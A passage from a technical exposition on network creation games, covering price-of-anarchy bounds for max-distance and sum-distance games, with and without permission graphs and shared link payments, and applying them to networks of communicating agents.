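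This leaves prices between n^(1−ε) and (1+ε)n. At α = n, a link costs as much as being one step farther from every agent on average, so these prices could easily arise in practice. The cluster argument gains little here, because n/α is close to 1. Demaine and colleagues placed the clusters farther away, where a link saves more steps, and obtained a weaker bound of 2^O(√log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

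That bound is more useful for theory than for sizing a deployment. For a million agents at α = n, its expression gives about 26,000, even before multiplying by an unstated constant. An older bound from Albers and colleagues, which grows like the cube root of n when α = n, gives about 1,500.

Nobody has found sum-distance equilibria in this range whose price of anarchy grows with n. Demaine and colleagues conjectured that it is constant at every link price α. In September 2026, Schlegel described the case where α is a constant multiple of n as the most important open question. The premise is therefore unproved around α = n. These results all assume that one agent can buy a link alone. When both ends must agree and pay, the efficiency loss can grow like √α even if every link is allowed.

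### The max-distance game

In the max-distance game, a price of α is comparable to a price of αn in the sum-distance game, because an agent counts one distance instead of n−1. After this rescaling, the best upper bounds for the two games are similar in pattern.

| Link price α in the max-distance game | Price of anarchy is at most |
|---|---|
| Below 2/(n−2) | 2 |
| From 2/(n−2) to n^(−ε) | 2 + (5/3)(4^m − 1), where m is 1/ε rounded up |
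| Between n^(−ε) and 19 | 2^O(√log n) |
| Above 19 | 3 |
| n or more | 2 |

Schlegel proved the bound in the second row, which equals 27 when α is at most 1/√n. Demaine and colleagues proved the bound for α of at least n, which has a short proof. If an agent drops a link on a cycle of L links, its longest distance grows by at most L−2, so an equilibrium has no cycle shorter than α+2. When α is at least n, any cycle would therefore need more than the n agents available, so the equilibrium must be a tree.

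Wang (2021), in *On Tree Equilibria in Max-Distance Network Creation Games*, proved that all equilibria are trees whenever α exceeds 19, lowering the previous threshold of 129. The proof counts links in a part of the network that contains cycles and stays connected when any one agent leaves. For α above 5, agents in such a part must average at least 2.2 links each. For α above 19, they must also average fewer than 2.2, so no such part can exist. Wang also showed that tree equilibria cost less than three times as much as the best network.

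An operator can often get a better estimate for a particular equilibrium from the network itself. If the link price α is at least 2/(n−2), the equilibrium costs at most 2 + 2r/(α+2) times the optimum, where r is the distance from the most central agent to the agent farthest from it. For example, if r is 3 and α is 1, the equilibrium costs at most four times the optimum. The loss can therefore be large only if even the most central agent is far from some other agent.

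### Schlegel's counterexample at α = 1

To make the price of anarchy grow, Schlegel needed a network in which every agent is far from some other agent but cannot fix this by adding only a few links. Schlegel started from a family of networks that *Distance-Uniform Graphs with Large Diameter* (Lavrov, Loh and Messegué, 2017) built from a variant of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. That paper used the networks to disprove a conjecture that if nearly all agents are the same distance apart, that distance can grow only logarithmically with the number of agents.

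Each agent in the original family stands for a word of k symbols, in which no two neighbouring symbols are the same. There are two ways to move from one word to another, and a link joins any two words that are one move apart:

- Change the last symbol.
- Find the longest ending in which two symbols alternate, and swap those two symbols throughout it. For example, 1-2-3-2 becomes 1-3-2-3.

Lavrov and colleagues proved that any word can reach any other in at most 2^k − 1 moves. If two words have no symbols in common, they are exactly that far apart. As in the Tower of Hanoi, each additional symbol roughly doubles the number of moves.

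Schlegel makes two copies of every word and links the first copy of one word to the second copy of another whenever the words are one move apart. Schlegel then splits each link in two by placing another agent in the middle. These middle agents buy both of their links, and the word agents buy none. In the resulting network, every agent is exactly R = 2^(k+1) steps from its farthest peer.

The alphabet is large enough that an agent cannot bring all of its distant peers closer with a few links. Suppose an agent buys up to R new links. Together, the agent and its new neighbours number at most R+1, and each uses at most 2k different symbols. Schlegel's alphabet has 2k(R+1) + 3 symbols, so at least three remain unused, enough to form a word that shares no symbols with any of these agents. This word is still far from all the new neighbours, so it is also far from the agent itself.

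The costs at α = 1 then leave no agent with a profitable change:

- **A word agent** buys nothing and has a cost of R. However many links it buys, some fresh agent remains at least R−1 steps away. It saves at most 1 and pays at least 1.
- **A middle agent** buys two links and has a cost of R+2. If it keeps or buys only one link, some agent is at least R+1 steps away, so its cost is still at least R+2. With two or more links, some agent is at least R steps away, and its cost is again at least R+2.

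A star of n agents costs 3n−2 at this price, while the distances alone in Schlegel's equilibrium cost nR, so the price of anarchy is above R/3. With base-2 logarithms, log n is roughly k², so R grows roughly like 2^√log n. Together with the general upper bound, this makes the price of anarchy 2^Θ(√log n) along this sequence of network sizes. The loss grows faster than any fixed power of log n, but this is visible only in very large networks.

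| Word length k | Agents | Distance to farthest peer | Equilibrium cost ÷ star cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59,280 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | About 120 million | 16 | 6.0 |
| 4 | About 1.3 trillion | 32 | 11.3 |

The premise is therefore not true in general for the max-distance game, although this construction gives no example of a large loss among twenty agents. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found all the original results and proofs in the paper, and Schlegel verified them.

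The equilibria also depend on agents being indifferent to buying certain links. A word agent can reduce its longest distance from R to R−1 by buying one link to a word agent in the other set of copies. At α = 1, the link's price equals this saving, so the agent gains nothing by buying it. At any lower price it would buy the link, making the network unstable. An operator could therefore remove this equilibrium by subsidising links slightly, though the agents might settle into another bad one. Schlegel leaves open which other prices allow unlimited loss, but the upper bounds confine them to the range between the vanishing prices in the table and 19.

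The construction does not carry over to the sum-distance game. Fresh targets prevent agents from gaining only if only the distance to the farthest agent counts, but in this game a link can lower an agent's total distance without bringing the farthest agent any closer.

### When agents can share the price of a link

In the cooperative version of the sum-distance game, any agent can contribute to any link, and the link exists if the contributions reach α. Demaine and colleagues call a state a collaborative equilibrium if no group of agents can gain by changing its members' contributions to a single link.

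Sharing the price of links removes some of the losses described earlier. If α is 1.5, two outer agents of a star can split the price of a link between them, each paying 0.75 to save one step. The 18-agent network with a core of three is also no longer stable at α = 6. A link from an outer agent to a second core agent saves its buyer only 6 but saves the whole group 12, so the agents who benefit can share the price and all gain.

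For complete host graphs, Demaine and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy in the cooperative game is at most polylogarithmic, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. The bound is O((log n)^3.32) when α is at most proportional to n, and O(√(n/α)·(log n)^3.58) when α is larger. The price of anarchy is constant when α is below n^(1−ε) or at least about n(log n)^7.16. These bounds cover the values of α around n, where the best bound without sharing is 2^O(√log n).

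The improvement comes from counting everyone who benefits from a link. Without sharing, u's own savings must justify a link from u to a distant cluster. With sharing, every agent near u can contribute to the link, because it also brings them closer to the agents behind the cluster. If every agent has at least Y agents within k steps, then each has at least Y²n/α within 5k+3 steps, unless some agent already has half the network within 4k+2. When α is close to n, each round roughly squares the number of agents within reach, whereas the earlier argument only multiplied it by a factor. About log log n rounds are then enough to reach half the network.

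For a million agents, (log n)^3.32 is still about 20,000, so the bound does not guarantee low losses at that size. A more immediate advantage of sharing is that agents can find an equilibrium by bidding on one link at a time, each offering what the link is worth to it. Every change lowers the group's total cost, so the process cannot repeat itself and must eventually stop.

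## Bounding the loss when each agent cares about its farthest peer

In the unrestricted max-distance game, the price of anarchy is below 3 whenever the link price α is above 19, and the known bad equilibria at α = 1 exceed 3 only with tens of thousands of agents. Restrictions can produce larger losses with far fewer agents. Bilò and colleagues constructed several permission graphs on which this happens, the simplest of which is a line with a few shortcuts.

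### A line of 101 agents with ten shortcuts

Suppose agents are numbered from 0 to 100, and each may link to the agents directly before and after it. Every tenth agent, starting with agent 0, is a gateway and may also link to the next gateway. This permits 100 links along the line and ten shortcuts, for a total of 110. The link price is α = 9.

Suppose the agents have built the whole line without shortcuts, and the ordinary agents between the gateways own all the links. An ordinary agent has no other links to buy, and dropping one it owns would split the network. A gateway could buy a shortcut, which replaces ten steps with one, but the rest of its route still runs along the line, so its longest distance falls by at most 9, which is what the shortcut costs. A second shortcut in the other direction would cost another 9 without raising that maximum saving. The line is therefore an equilibrium,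 and at any price above 9 a gateway would lose by buying a shortcut.

The group would gain far more from a shortcut than the agent that builds it would. A link between agents 40 and 50 would save agent 40 nine steps but reduce the sum of all the agents' longest distances by 819.

The line's links cost 900 in total. The longest distances range from 50 for the middle agent to 100 for the two at the ends, and they sum to 7,600, so the social cost is 8,500. No other connected network of permitted links has a higher social cost. A line has the largest sum of longest distances that 101 connected agents can have, and adding a shortcut that closes a loop raises the link cost by 9 but reduces that sum by more than 250.

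With all ten shortcuts in place, the links cost 990 and the longest distances sum to 1,409, for a total of 2,399. Each shortcut closes a loop, so the group can drop the line link between the loop's middle agent and its neighbour on the side away from agent 50. Dropping these ten links leaves every agent's longest distance unchanged and lowers the total to 2,309. This is the best permitted network, because it has the fewest links that can connect everyone and its longest distances are as short as the permissions allow.

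Without restrictions, the best network is a star, which costs 900 for links and 201 for distance, or 1,101 in all. The line costs 7.7 times as much, which is the product of a factor of 3.7 from selfishness (8,500 ÷ 2,309) and a factor of 2.1 from the restriction (2,309 ÷ 1,101).

The network that costs 2,309 is also an equilibrium at this price, if each link belongs to whichever of its two agents is nearer agent 50. Bilò and colleagues proved this more generally. Suppose all permitted links are in place and measure each agent's distance to its farthest peer. Let R be the smallest of these distances, and call an agent with that distance the centre. If α is at least R, the tree of shortest routes from the centre is an equilibrium when each agent buys the links that lead away from the centre. An agent's distance to its farthest peer is at most 2R in this tree and can't fall below R, so an additional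 link saves the agent at most R and costs at least R.

Here R, the distance from agent 50 to its farthest peers, is 9, so α = 9 is just enough. The same agents, with the same permissions and prices, can therefore settle on a network with a total cost of 8,500 or one with a total cost of 2,309, depending on where they start. If an operator launches them on the better network, selfishness causes no loss as long as they stay there. More generally, a tree of this kind costs at most twice as much as the best permitted network.

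### More permissions can raise the price of anarchy

If the agents may link only along the line, the price of anarchy is 1, as it was for ten agents in a line, and the equilibrium cost is 8,500. Permitting the ten shortcuts lowers the cost of the best network but leaves the cost of the worst equilibrium at 8,500, so the price of anarchy rises to 3.7.

If the operator permits every link, the line is no longer stable, because agent 0 would add a link to agent 50. The link would add 9 to agent 0's cost but cut its longest distance from 100 to 51. Wang uses the same move, a link from an outermost agent to a central one, to prove that no two agents in a stable tree are more than 2α + 3 steps apart. At α = 9 this limit is 21 steps, and any stable tree costs less than three times as much as the star.

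This doesn't fully settle how the unrestricted price of anarchy compares with 3.7, because nobody has ruled out costlier equilibria with cycles at α = 9. Wang's theorem rules them out above α = 19, so a full comparison is possible for a line of 201 agents at α = 20 with a shortcut between each pair of successive gateways.

| Permitted links (201 agents, α = 20) | Worst equilibrium | Best permitted network | Price of anarchy |
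|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 34,200 | 34,200 | 1 |
| Line and 20 shortcuts | 34,200 | 8,314 | 4.1 |
| Every link | Less than 13,203 | 4,401 | Less than 3 |

As the operator tightens the rules from the bottom row to the top, the price of anarchy first rises and then falls to 1. The first tightening can make the agents much worse off, because it makes possible an equilibrium that costs more than 2.5 times as much as any equilibrium without restrictions. The second tightening leaves the worst equilibrium unchanged and removes the better networks the agents might have formed. An operator who judged the rules by the price of anarchy alone would choose the line, which guarantees a cost of 34,200.

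### What limits the loss on any permission graph

Wang's argument about stable trees fails if the rules forbid the link to the central agent. Arguments that an agent would have dropped a link still work, because no permission rule forces an agent to keep one. The upper bounds that hold for every permission graph rely on these arguments about dropping links.

Bilò and colleagues' main bound considers an agent that keeps only some of its links. Take any equilibrium, choose its most central agent, and let r be the distance from there to the farthest agent. The shortest routes from the central agent form a tree in which no two agents are more than 2r steps apart. Any agent could drop all its links outside this tree and still have a longest distance of at most 2r. It has chosen not to, so it pays no more now than it would after dropping them. The tree has n−1 links, and adding up the costs of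 all the agents gives

cost of the equilibrium ≤ α(n−1) + 2nr.

The best permitted network also needs at least n−1 links, and every agent's longest distance in it is at least R, so

cost of the best permitted network ≥ α(n−1) + nR.

For the 101 agents on the line, r is 50 and R is 9, so the loss from selfishness is at most 11,000 ÷ 1,809, or 6.1. The true figure is 3.7. The bound is much tighter when an equilibrium's most central agent is about as close to its farthest peer as the permissions allow. In the supply chain of 20 agents, the agents might settle on a star of gateways at α = 6. Then r and R are both 2, and the star costs at most 194 ÷ 154, or 1.26, times as much as the best permitted network.

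Since r is never more than half the number of agents, the price of anarchy on any permission graph is O(1 + n/(α+R)). It can be large only if the link price α is small compared with n and the permissions would let at least one agent be close to all the others.

The same formula gives the bound of O(1+h) for a permission graph with n−1+h links. A connected equilibrium leaves out at most h of the permitted links. By a known result on graphs, removing h links from a network that stays connected multiplies its longest distance by at most h+1. So r is at most 2(h+1)R, and the price of anarchy is at most 4(h+1).

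For the line with ten shortcuts this gives only 44, but the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to h, the number of shortcuts. If the stretches between gateways are much longer than h, and α equals the number of steps that a shortcut saves, the price of anarchy is close to (3h+4)/7. That is 4.9 with ten shortcuts and 43 with a hundred. It grows because each additional shortcut is another link that the group needs but no agent will buy.

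When the link price α is at least n, the price of anarchy is at most 2 on every permission graph. Demaine and colleagues proved this for the unrestricted game, and Bilò and colleagues point out that the same proof works on permission graphs. Every equilibrium at these prices is still a tree, which costs at most α(n−1) for links and n(n−1) for distance. Because α ≥ n, the total is at most 2α(n−1). Every connected network costs at least α(n−1), so an equilibrium costs at most twice the optimum.

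The unrestricted star also costs at least α(n−1), so at these prices selfishness and the restriction together raise the social cost by at most a factor of 2, provided the permissions allow a connected network. A higher link price can lower the price of anarchy while leaving the agents worse off. If α rises from 9 to 101 for the 101 agents on the line, the price of anarchy falls from 3.7 to 1.5, but the line's social cost rises from 8,500 to 17,700. The ratio falls because every connected network's social cost now includes the same large amount for its first 100 links.

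**Stable trees.** One argument about adding links still holds because it concerns only permitted links. Suppose two agents may link to each other but haven't. If the worse-placed agent bought the link, its longest distance would be at most one more than the other agent's. So in an equilibrium, their longest distances differ by at most 1+α. On the 101-agent line, agents 0 and 10 reach this limit, with longest distances of 100 and 90.

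Applied along a chain of permitted links, this limit means that the longest distances of two agents s permitted links apart differ by at most (1+α)s. In a tree, the outermost agents' longest distance is about twice the central agent's, so the limit keeps the tree small if the permission graph is compact and links are cheap. Bilò and colleagues conclude that a stable tree costs at most O(min{1+α, R}) times as much as the best permitted network. When links are cheap, a very large loss therefore requires an equilibrium with cycles, in which no agent is much more central than the others.

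### Grids and equal permissions

The line with shortcuts might look contrived, so Bilò and colleagues also studied a square grid, in which each agent may link only to its neighbours above, below, left and right. For example, each agent could control one area of a warehouse and be allowed to contact only agents in adjacent areas.

In a 10-by-10 grid of agents where each link costs α = 9, the agents can settle on a network in which every column is linked from top to bottom but neighboring columns are joined by only one link, alternately in row 5 and row 1. A message crossing the grid then has to travel four steps up or down in each column it passes through. An agent could buy a missing sideways link to avoid one of these detours, but that would bring it at most 8 steps closer to its farthest peer, which is less than the link's price of 9.

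This network costs 4,821. The agents could instead form a comb, with all the columns complete and every crossing in row 5. The comb has the same number of links and costs 2,341, so the price of anarchy is at least 2.06. An unrestricted star of 100 agents would cost 1,090.

The detours can be longer when links cost more. In general, the winding network's crossings are about α/2 rows apart, up to the full height of the grid. The price of anarchy is Ω(1 + min{α, n/α}), and this bound is largest when α is near √n. At lower link prices, agents buy links to avoid all but short detours. At much higher prices, the total cost of links outweighs the distances in both good and bad networks. When α is at least about √n, the lower bound matches the general upper bound up to a constant factor.

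Giving all agents the same number of permissions does not prevent such losses. Bilò and colleagues took the line with shortcuts and attached small, densely permitted clusters to its agents until every agent had exactly k permitted links. The agents in the clusters buy one link each, and the line remains stable without its shortcuts. For any k from 3 up to a limit that depends on n and α, the price of anarchy on these graphs is Ω(1 + min{α, n/(αk)}). Other graphs with k permissions per agent may have a much lower price of anarchy, so an operator can't judge a permission graph by counting each agent's permissions.

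### A network in which agents leave free links unused

On the grid and the line, agents skip the useful links because those links cost too much. Agents may also skip links that cost almost nothing if each link is useful only once other agents have bought theirs.

The example builds on a network from *Basic Network Creation Games* (Alon, Demaine and colleagues, 2010), which studies agents that can only swap or delete one link at a time. The network is a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join, so a path that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. Each agent has two coordinates between 0 and 2k−1 with an even sum, and links to its four diagonal neighbours. Every step changes both coordinates by one, so the distance between two agents is the larger of their coordinate gaps, measured the shorter way round. Every agent's farthest peer is at distance k.

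Alon and colleagues showed that in a torus, no single new link shortens an agent's longest distance, k, because at least one other agent always remains k steps away. But an agent in the full game can buy several links at once. Four links, one to the middle of each quadrant around it, roughly halve its longest distance. In a torus of 20,000 agents, where k is 100, they shorten that distance by at least 49 steps, so the agent would buy them at any price up to 12 per link.

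Bilò and colleagues used permissions to rule out these purchases. They kept the agents of the torus as junctions and replaced each link between them with a chain of ℓ = 2(1 + ⌈α⌉) links through additional agents. A junction may link directly to any junction in its own row or column, but not to one in the middle of a quadrant. The agents on the chains may link only to their two neighbours.

The network of chains is an equilibrium in which the junctions buy nothing:

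- **A junction** has a longest distance of ℓk. The junction halfway round the torus in both directions is that far away. Every junction in the first one's row or column is also ℓk from this opposite junction, because one of the two coordinate gaps is still k. Even if the junction bought every link available to it, its longest distance would not fall.
- **A chain agent** can only drop links. Dropping one saves α but lengthens its longest distance by at least ℓ/2, which is more than α.

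The permitted links could form a compact network. A direct link along a row followed by one along a column connects any junction to half of the others, and one additional chain reaches the rest. But each agent can build links only for itself, so a junction can build only the first of these two links, which brings the opposite junction no closer until another junction builds the second. As a result, neither link is built.

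The price of anarchy on this graph is Ω(√(n/(1+α))) for any α that grows more slowly than n. This includes α = 0, so the loss can grow like √n even if links are free. Without restrictions, Wang notes that the price of anarchy is 1 for α below 1/(n−2), so selfish agents lose no efficiency when links are nearly free.

### How the restricted and unrestricted losses compare at α = 1

At α = 1, each chain on the torus has four links, and the network has n = 14k² agents, each at least 4k links from its farthest peer. In the permission graph, every agent is within six links of any chosen junction. A tree of shortest routes from that junction therefore keeps all agents within 12 links of each other and costs less than 13n in total. The price of anarchy is therefore at least about 4k/13, or 3.1 for 1,400 agents (k = 10).

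The worst unrestricted equilibria known at this price are those of Schlegel. The table sets them beside tori of about the same size.

| Agents | Loss in Schlegel's unrestricted equilibrium | Loss on the restricted torus |
|---|---|---|
| 59,280 | 3.3 | At least 20 |
| About 120 million | 6.0 | At least 900 |
| About 1.3 trillion | 11.3 | At least 94,000 |

Both columns give lower bounds, so an unrestricted equilibrium worse than Schlegel's may exist. The best upper bound on the unrestricted loss grows roughly like 4^√(log₂ n). Ignoring constant factors, √n exceeds this expression above 65,536 agents by a widening margin, so the gap between the restricted and unrestricted games is certain for very large groups. For a few hundred agents, the torus provides almost no evidence of a gap, and the line with shortcuts is a better example of the risk.

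No one yet knows how bad the worst permission graph can be when α is small. At α = 1, the lower bound grows like √n, but the general upper bound grows like n if the permission graph is compact. The gap closes only once α reaches about √n.

The known lower bounds fall, rise and then fall again as the link price α increases. For a million agents, ignoring constant factors, the torus gives about 700 at α = 1 and 100 at α = 100, while the grid gives 1,000 at α = 1,000. The dip at α = 100 may mean only that nobody has yet found the worst permission graph for that price, since the upper bound there still allows a loss of about 10,000. From α = 1,000 the lower bound falls in proportion to 1/α, and at α = 1,000,000 the price of anarchy is at most 2 whatever the permissions.

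## Bounding the loss when each agent cares about its average distance

Agents that count only their farthest peer leave even free links unused on the torus, but agents that count their distances to everyone build every permitted link when α is below 1. Buying a missing link would bring an agent at least one step closer to the agent at the other end. Building every permitted link is also best for the group, because each link cuts the total distance between agents by at least two steps. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 on every permission graph when α is below 1.

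At higher prices, restrictions can cause large losses in the sum-distance game too. Demaine and colleagues showed in the 2009 paper that introduced host graphs that the loss grows no faster than √α while α is below n, never grows faster than √n, and becomes small again once α is far above n².

### How far apart selfish agents can end up

If two agents may link to each other but have not done so in an equilibrium, the link would save each of them at most α. They are therefore at most 2√α + 1 steps apart, by the same argument as in the unrestricted game, which requires only that this one link be available.

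Now take two agents, u and v, that are d permitted links apart, and follow the shortest permitted route from u to v. Suppose one agent on this route is x steps from u in the network that the agents have built, and the next agent on the route has no link to it. If the next agent bought that link, it would get closer to the x+1 agents on the existing path back to u, including u itself. It would save the same number of steps, or more, to each of them. These savings total at most α, so the next agent is at most

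x + 1 + α/(x+1)

steps from u. The farther the route has already come from u, the less each further permitted link can add. Adding up these increases along the route, and using the limit of 2√α + 1 for the first link, shows that u and v are at most d + 2√(αd) steps apart. Demaine and colleagues state this result without the constant, as O(d + √(αd)).

The stretch is therefore proportionally worst for agents that are close together under the rules. At α = 6, two agents with a permitted link between them may end up five steps apart, while two agents that are 24 permitted links apart end up at most 48 steps apart. In general, agents that are 4α or more permitted links apart end up at most twice that far apart.

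### From distances to costs

Long distances are only part of the social cost, so the proof also has to limit what agents spend on links. The argument about dropping links from the max-distance game works here with sums in place of maximums, if the tree of shortest routes starts from the agent with the smallest total distance to the others. It gives

cost of the equilibrium ≤ α(n−1) + 2 × (sum of all distances in the equilibrium).

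The best permitted network also needs at least n−1 links, and its distances cannot be shorter than they would be with every permitted link in place. Combining this with the limit on stretch gives three upper bounds on the price of anarchy, which hold for every permission graph that can connect the agents:

- **2 + 4√α.** No distance grows by a factor of more than 1 + 2√α, and the cost formula counts distances twice.
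- **2 + 2√n.** The extra distance 2√(αd) is never more than √n × (α/n + d). Summed over all pairs, the α/n terms come to α(n−1), which the best network has to spend on links anyway.
- **(α + n²/2) ÷ (α + n).** In any connected network, some agent's distances sum to at most n²/4, as they do for the middle agent of a line.

Demaine and colleagues bound the price of anarchy by O(√α) when α is below n, and by O(min(√n, n²/α)) when α is between n and n². When α is above n², the price of anarchy is constant.

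The bounds also cover agents that only consider one change at a time. The limit on stretch only requires agents to consider buying a single link. The limit on spending holds even if agents only consider dropping a single link, because an agent that would gain by dropping several links would also gain by dropping just one of them. Gawendowicz and colleagues proved this for the bilateral game, and their proof uses only that agent's own costs, so it also applies to links that one agent buys alone.

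### A ring with twenty shortcuts

Suppose 100 agents are arranged in a ring, and each may link to its two neighbours. Every fifth agent is a gateway and may also link to the next gateway in either direction. The permitted links therefore form a long ring of 100 links through all the agents and a short ring of 20 links through only the gateways. The link price is α = 250.

Suppose the agents have built the long ring and no shortcuts, and the ordinary agents own all the links. This is an equilibrium:

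- **An ordinary agent** may link only to its two neighbours, so all it can do is drop a link. That would turn the ring into a line with this agent at one end. The sum of its distances would rise from 2,500 to 4,950, far more than the 250 it would save.
- **A gateway** owns nothing, so all it can do is buy shortcuts. A shortcut replaces five steps with one, but helps only with the agents on that side of the ring. It saves the gateway 188 steps and costs 250. Buying shortcuts in both directions costs 500 and saves at most 376.

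One shortcut would save the group 9,212 steps, about 37 times its price. Almost all of that saving would go to agents that can't influence whether the gateway buys it.

The long ring costs 275,000, of which 25,000 is for links. The agents could instead build the short ring and attach the ordinary agents to their nearest gateways. That network also has 100 links but costs 98,600, which is within 1% of the lowest cost the rules allow. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 2.8. The cheaper network is also stable at this link price if each gateway owns one link of the short ring and each ordinary agent owns the link that leads toward its gateway. As with the line of 101 agents, the outcome depends on where the agents start.

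An unrestricted star of 100 agents would cost 44,352. The long ring costs 6.2 times as much, the product of a factor of 2.8 from selfishness and a factor of 2.2 from the restriction. Because α is above 2n, every unrestricted equilibrium is a tree by Dippel and Vetta's theorem, and costs at most five times as much as the star, or 221,760. So the restriction allows an equilibrium that costs more than any the agents could reach without it.

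### How the loss grows with the link price

The same design works with any number of agents, n, and a gateway every k links. A shortcut saves its buyer k−1 steps to about half the agents, or slightly less than (k−1)n/2 in total. The long ring therefore stays stable as long as k is no more than about 2α/n, where α is the price of a link.

In the long ring, the average distance is n/4. In the better network, it is about n/(4k) around the short ring, plus k/2 for getting to and from the gateways. Both networks have n links. Dividing both costs by n gives

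loss ≈ (α + n²/4) ÷ (α + nk/2 + n²/(4k)).

When α is well below n^1.5, the best choice of k is the longest stable detour, and the loss is about 2α/n. At α = n, for example, detours of three links are stable and a large long ring costs about three times as much as the better network. The loss peaks at about √n/4, when α is about n^1.5/4 and k is about √n/2. For larger α, links account for so much of both networks' cost that distances matter less, and the loss shrinks in proportion to n²/α. The price of anarchy is therefore Ω(min{α/n, n²/α}), the lower bound that Demaine and colleagues state for agents that buy links without sharing payments. They omit the proof from their conference paper, saying only that the construction is similar to the one for shared payments.

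At α = n^1.5, this lower bound matches the upper bound of O(√n) up to a constant factor, so the price of anarchy under restriction is Θ(√n). Without restrictions, it is at most 5 at the same α for more than four agents, because n^1.5 is then above 2n and every equilibrium is a tree. This comparison is the clearest proof that restrictions can make selfish linking less efficient in the sum-distance game. It doesn't depend on any conjecture about the unrestricted game, and the gap increases without limit as the number of agents grows.

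The upper and lower bounds agree, up to constants, when α is at least n^1.5. Between n and n^1.5 there is a gap. At α = 10n, for example, the ring has a loss of about 20 in very large groups, while the upper bound still grows like √n. Below n, Demaine and colleagues give no lower bound that grows with the number of agents. The ring construction requires detours of at least two links, which are stable only when α is at least n/2 − 1. A large ring loses a factor of about 2 at that threshold, and the construction gives no lower bound below it. The upper bound of O(√α) still allows larger losses when α is below n.

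Later papers do not all report the lower bound correctly. Bilò and colleagues' paper on the max-distance game gives it as Demaine and colleagues state it. *Geometric Network Creation Games* (Bilò, Friedrich and colleagues, 2020) instead quotes min{√(α/n), n²/α}, the weaker bound for shared payments, and concludes that the highest tight bound is Θ(α^(1/5)), at α = n^(5/3). With the original bound, the peak is Θ(α^(1/3)), at α = n^1.5. For a million agents, ignoring constants, the peak loss is 100 with the weaker bound and 1,000 with the original.

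### Why sharing the price does not remove the loss

In the cooperative game, agents can share the price of a link, so the 100 agents would not have to keep the long ring. A shortcut would save the group 9,212 steps, so they would easily contribute the 250 needed to build it.

Sharing also tightens the upper bound. If a permitted link is missing and its ends are g steps apart, adding it would shorten routes between agents near one end and agents near the other. At least about g agents are near each end, and each pair across the link would save a number of steps proportional to g, so the total saving is proportional to g³. A lone buyer counts only its own routes and saves about g². Neighbours in the permission graph can therefore be only O(α^(1/3)) steps apart instead of O(√α). Demaine and colleagues derive a price of anarchy of O(α^(1/3)) for α below n and O(n^(1/3)) for α between n and n^(5/3).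 Above n^(5/3), this bound falls roughly in proportion to n²/α.

To show that a loss can remain, they changed the permission graph so that no single link makes a shortcut. They placed a middle agent between each pair of neighbouring gateways, so the short route now consists of two links, one from each gateway to the middle agent. The rules also permit three detours of k links each, one between the two gateways and one from the middle agent to each gateway.

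In the bad equilibrium, the gateways are joined by their k-link detours, which form the long ring. Each middle agent is attached to this ring by one of its own detours. If a middle agent linked directly to the gateway on its other side, the new route between the two gateways would have k+1 steps, one more than the detour they already use. A direct link to the nearer gateway would not give the two gateways a shorter route either. Either link therefore shortens distances only to or from agents on the middle agent's own two detours, and there are fewer than 2k of these agents. Each gets less than 3k steps closer to any other agent. Counting both ends of every pair, the group's total distance would fall by less than 12k²n.

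If α is at least 12k²n, no coalition will buy any of these links. The detours can therefore grow in proportion to √(α/n), which gives a price of anarchy of Ω(min{√(α/n), n²/α}). Without sharing, an agent buying a link in the same graph would save fewer than 3k steps to each of n agents, or 3kn in total. The detours could then grow in proportion to α/n, as they do on the simple ring.

At α = n^(5/3), the lower bound on the loss with shared payments is Ω(n^(1/3)), and the upper bound grows at the same rate. The loss is modest until the group is very large. With 10,000 agents, the longest stable detours at that price have six links, and the bad equilibrium costs about 1.8 times as much as the better network. With a million agents, the bad equilibrium costs about six times as much as the better network.

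The remaining loss comes from agents negotiating one link at a time. In the example with 10,000 agents, building both links of a shortcut would save the group more than ten times what the two links cost. An operator who lets agents share payments should also let them make offers on several links at once, on the condition that all of them are built.

### The bounds for 20, 10,000 and a million agents

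The table applies the results for agents that buy links on their own. For each group size, it shows a low price (α = 6) and a price close to the one at which the ring causes the largest loss. The ring column gives a loss that at least one permission graph allows. The next column gives the smallest of the three upper bounds on the loss, which holds for every permission graph.

| Agents | Link price α | Loss on the ring | Upper bound, any permission graph | Upper bound, every link allowed |
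|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | None | 7.9 | 6 |
| 20 | 23 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 6 | None | 11.8 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 250,000 | 25 | 193 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | None | 11.8 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 million | 250 | 1,993 | 1.5 |

For 20 agents, these theorems cannot establish that restricting links increases the loss from selfishness. The ring loses a factor of 1.5 at α = 23, but the upper bound for unrestricted links at the same α is above 1.5. The operator of such a small system would learn more by working out the equilibria directly, as in the supply-chain example, where the loss from selfishness was 1.15.

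For large groups, the effect of restricting links depends on the link price. At α = 6, a restriction can raise the guaranteed limit on the loss from 4 to 11.8, but the actual loss need not be close to either figure. At the high link prices, the ring's loss is certain to exceed the unrestricted limit, by a factor of 5 for 10,000 agents and more than 160 for a million.

### Do agents' links ever cost that much?

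A price of 250,000 steps sounds absurd, but in a group of 10,000 an agent may exchange hardly any messages with each peer, which makes a step cheap and α high. It is easier to judge the ratio α/n, which is approximately

(cost of one link) ÷ (cost of one extra step on every message the agent sends).

In the supply chain of 20 agents, each agent sends 1,900 messages a month at 5 cents per step, so one extra step on all of them costs $95 a month. A link costs $30 a month, and α/n, the ratio of the link's cost to that of the extra step, is about 0.3. It would pass 1 if each agent sent fewer than 600 messages a month, or if a link cost more than about $100. Among 10,000 such agents, the ring would cause its greatest loss if α/n were 25, which would require a link price of about $2,400 a month. Among a million agents, α/n would have to be 250, and the link price about $24,000 a month.

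The technical cost of opening a link is far below this. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026) measures the handshakes agents use to open connections. When a network round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a new encrypted connection adds two round trips, or a tenth of a second, to the handshake itself. A relay that has to run a language model takes much longer. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026) timed a three-agent workflow, and the one agent that used a language model to interpret text took most of the total time.

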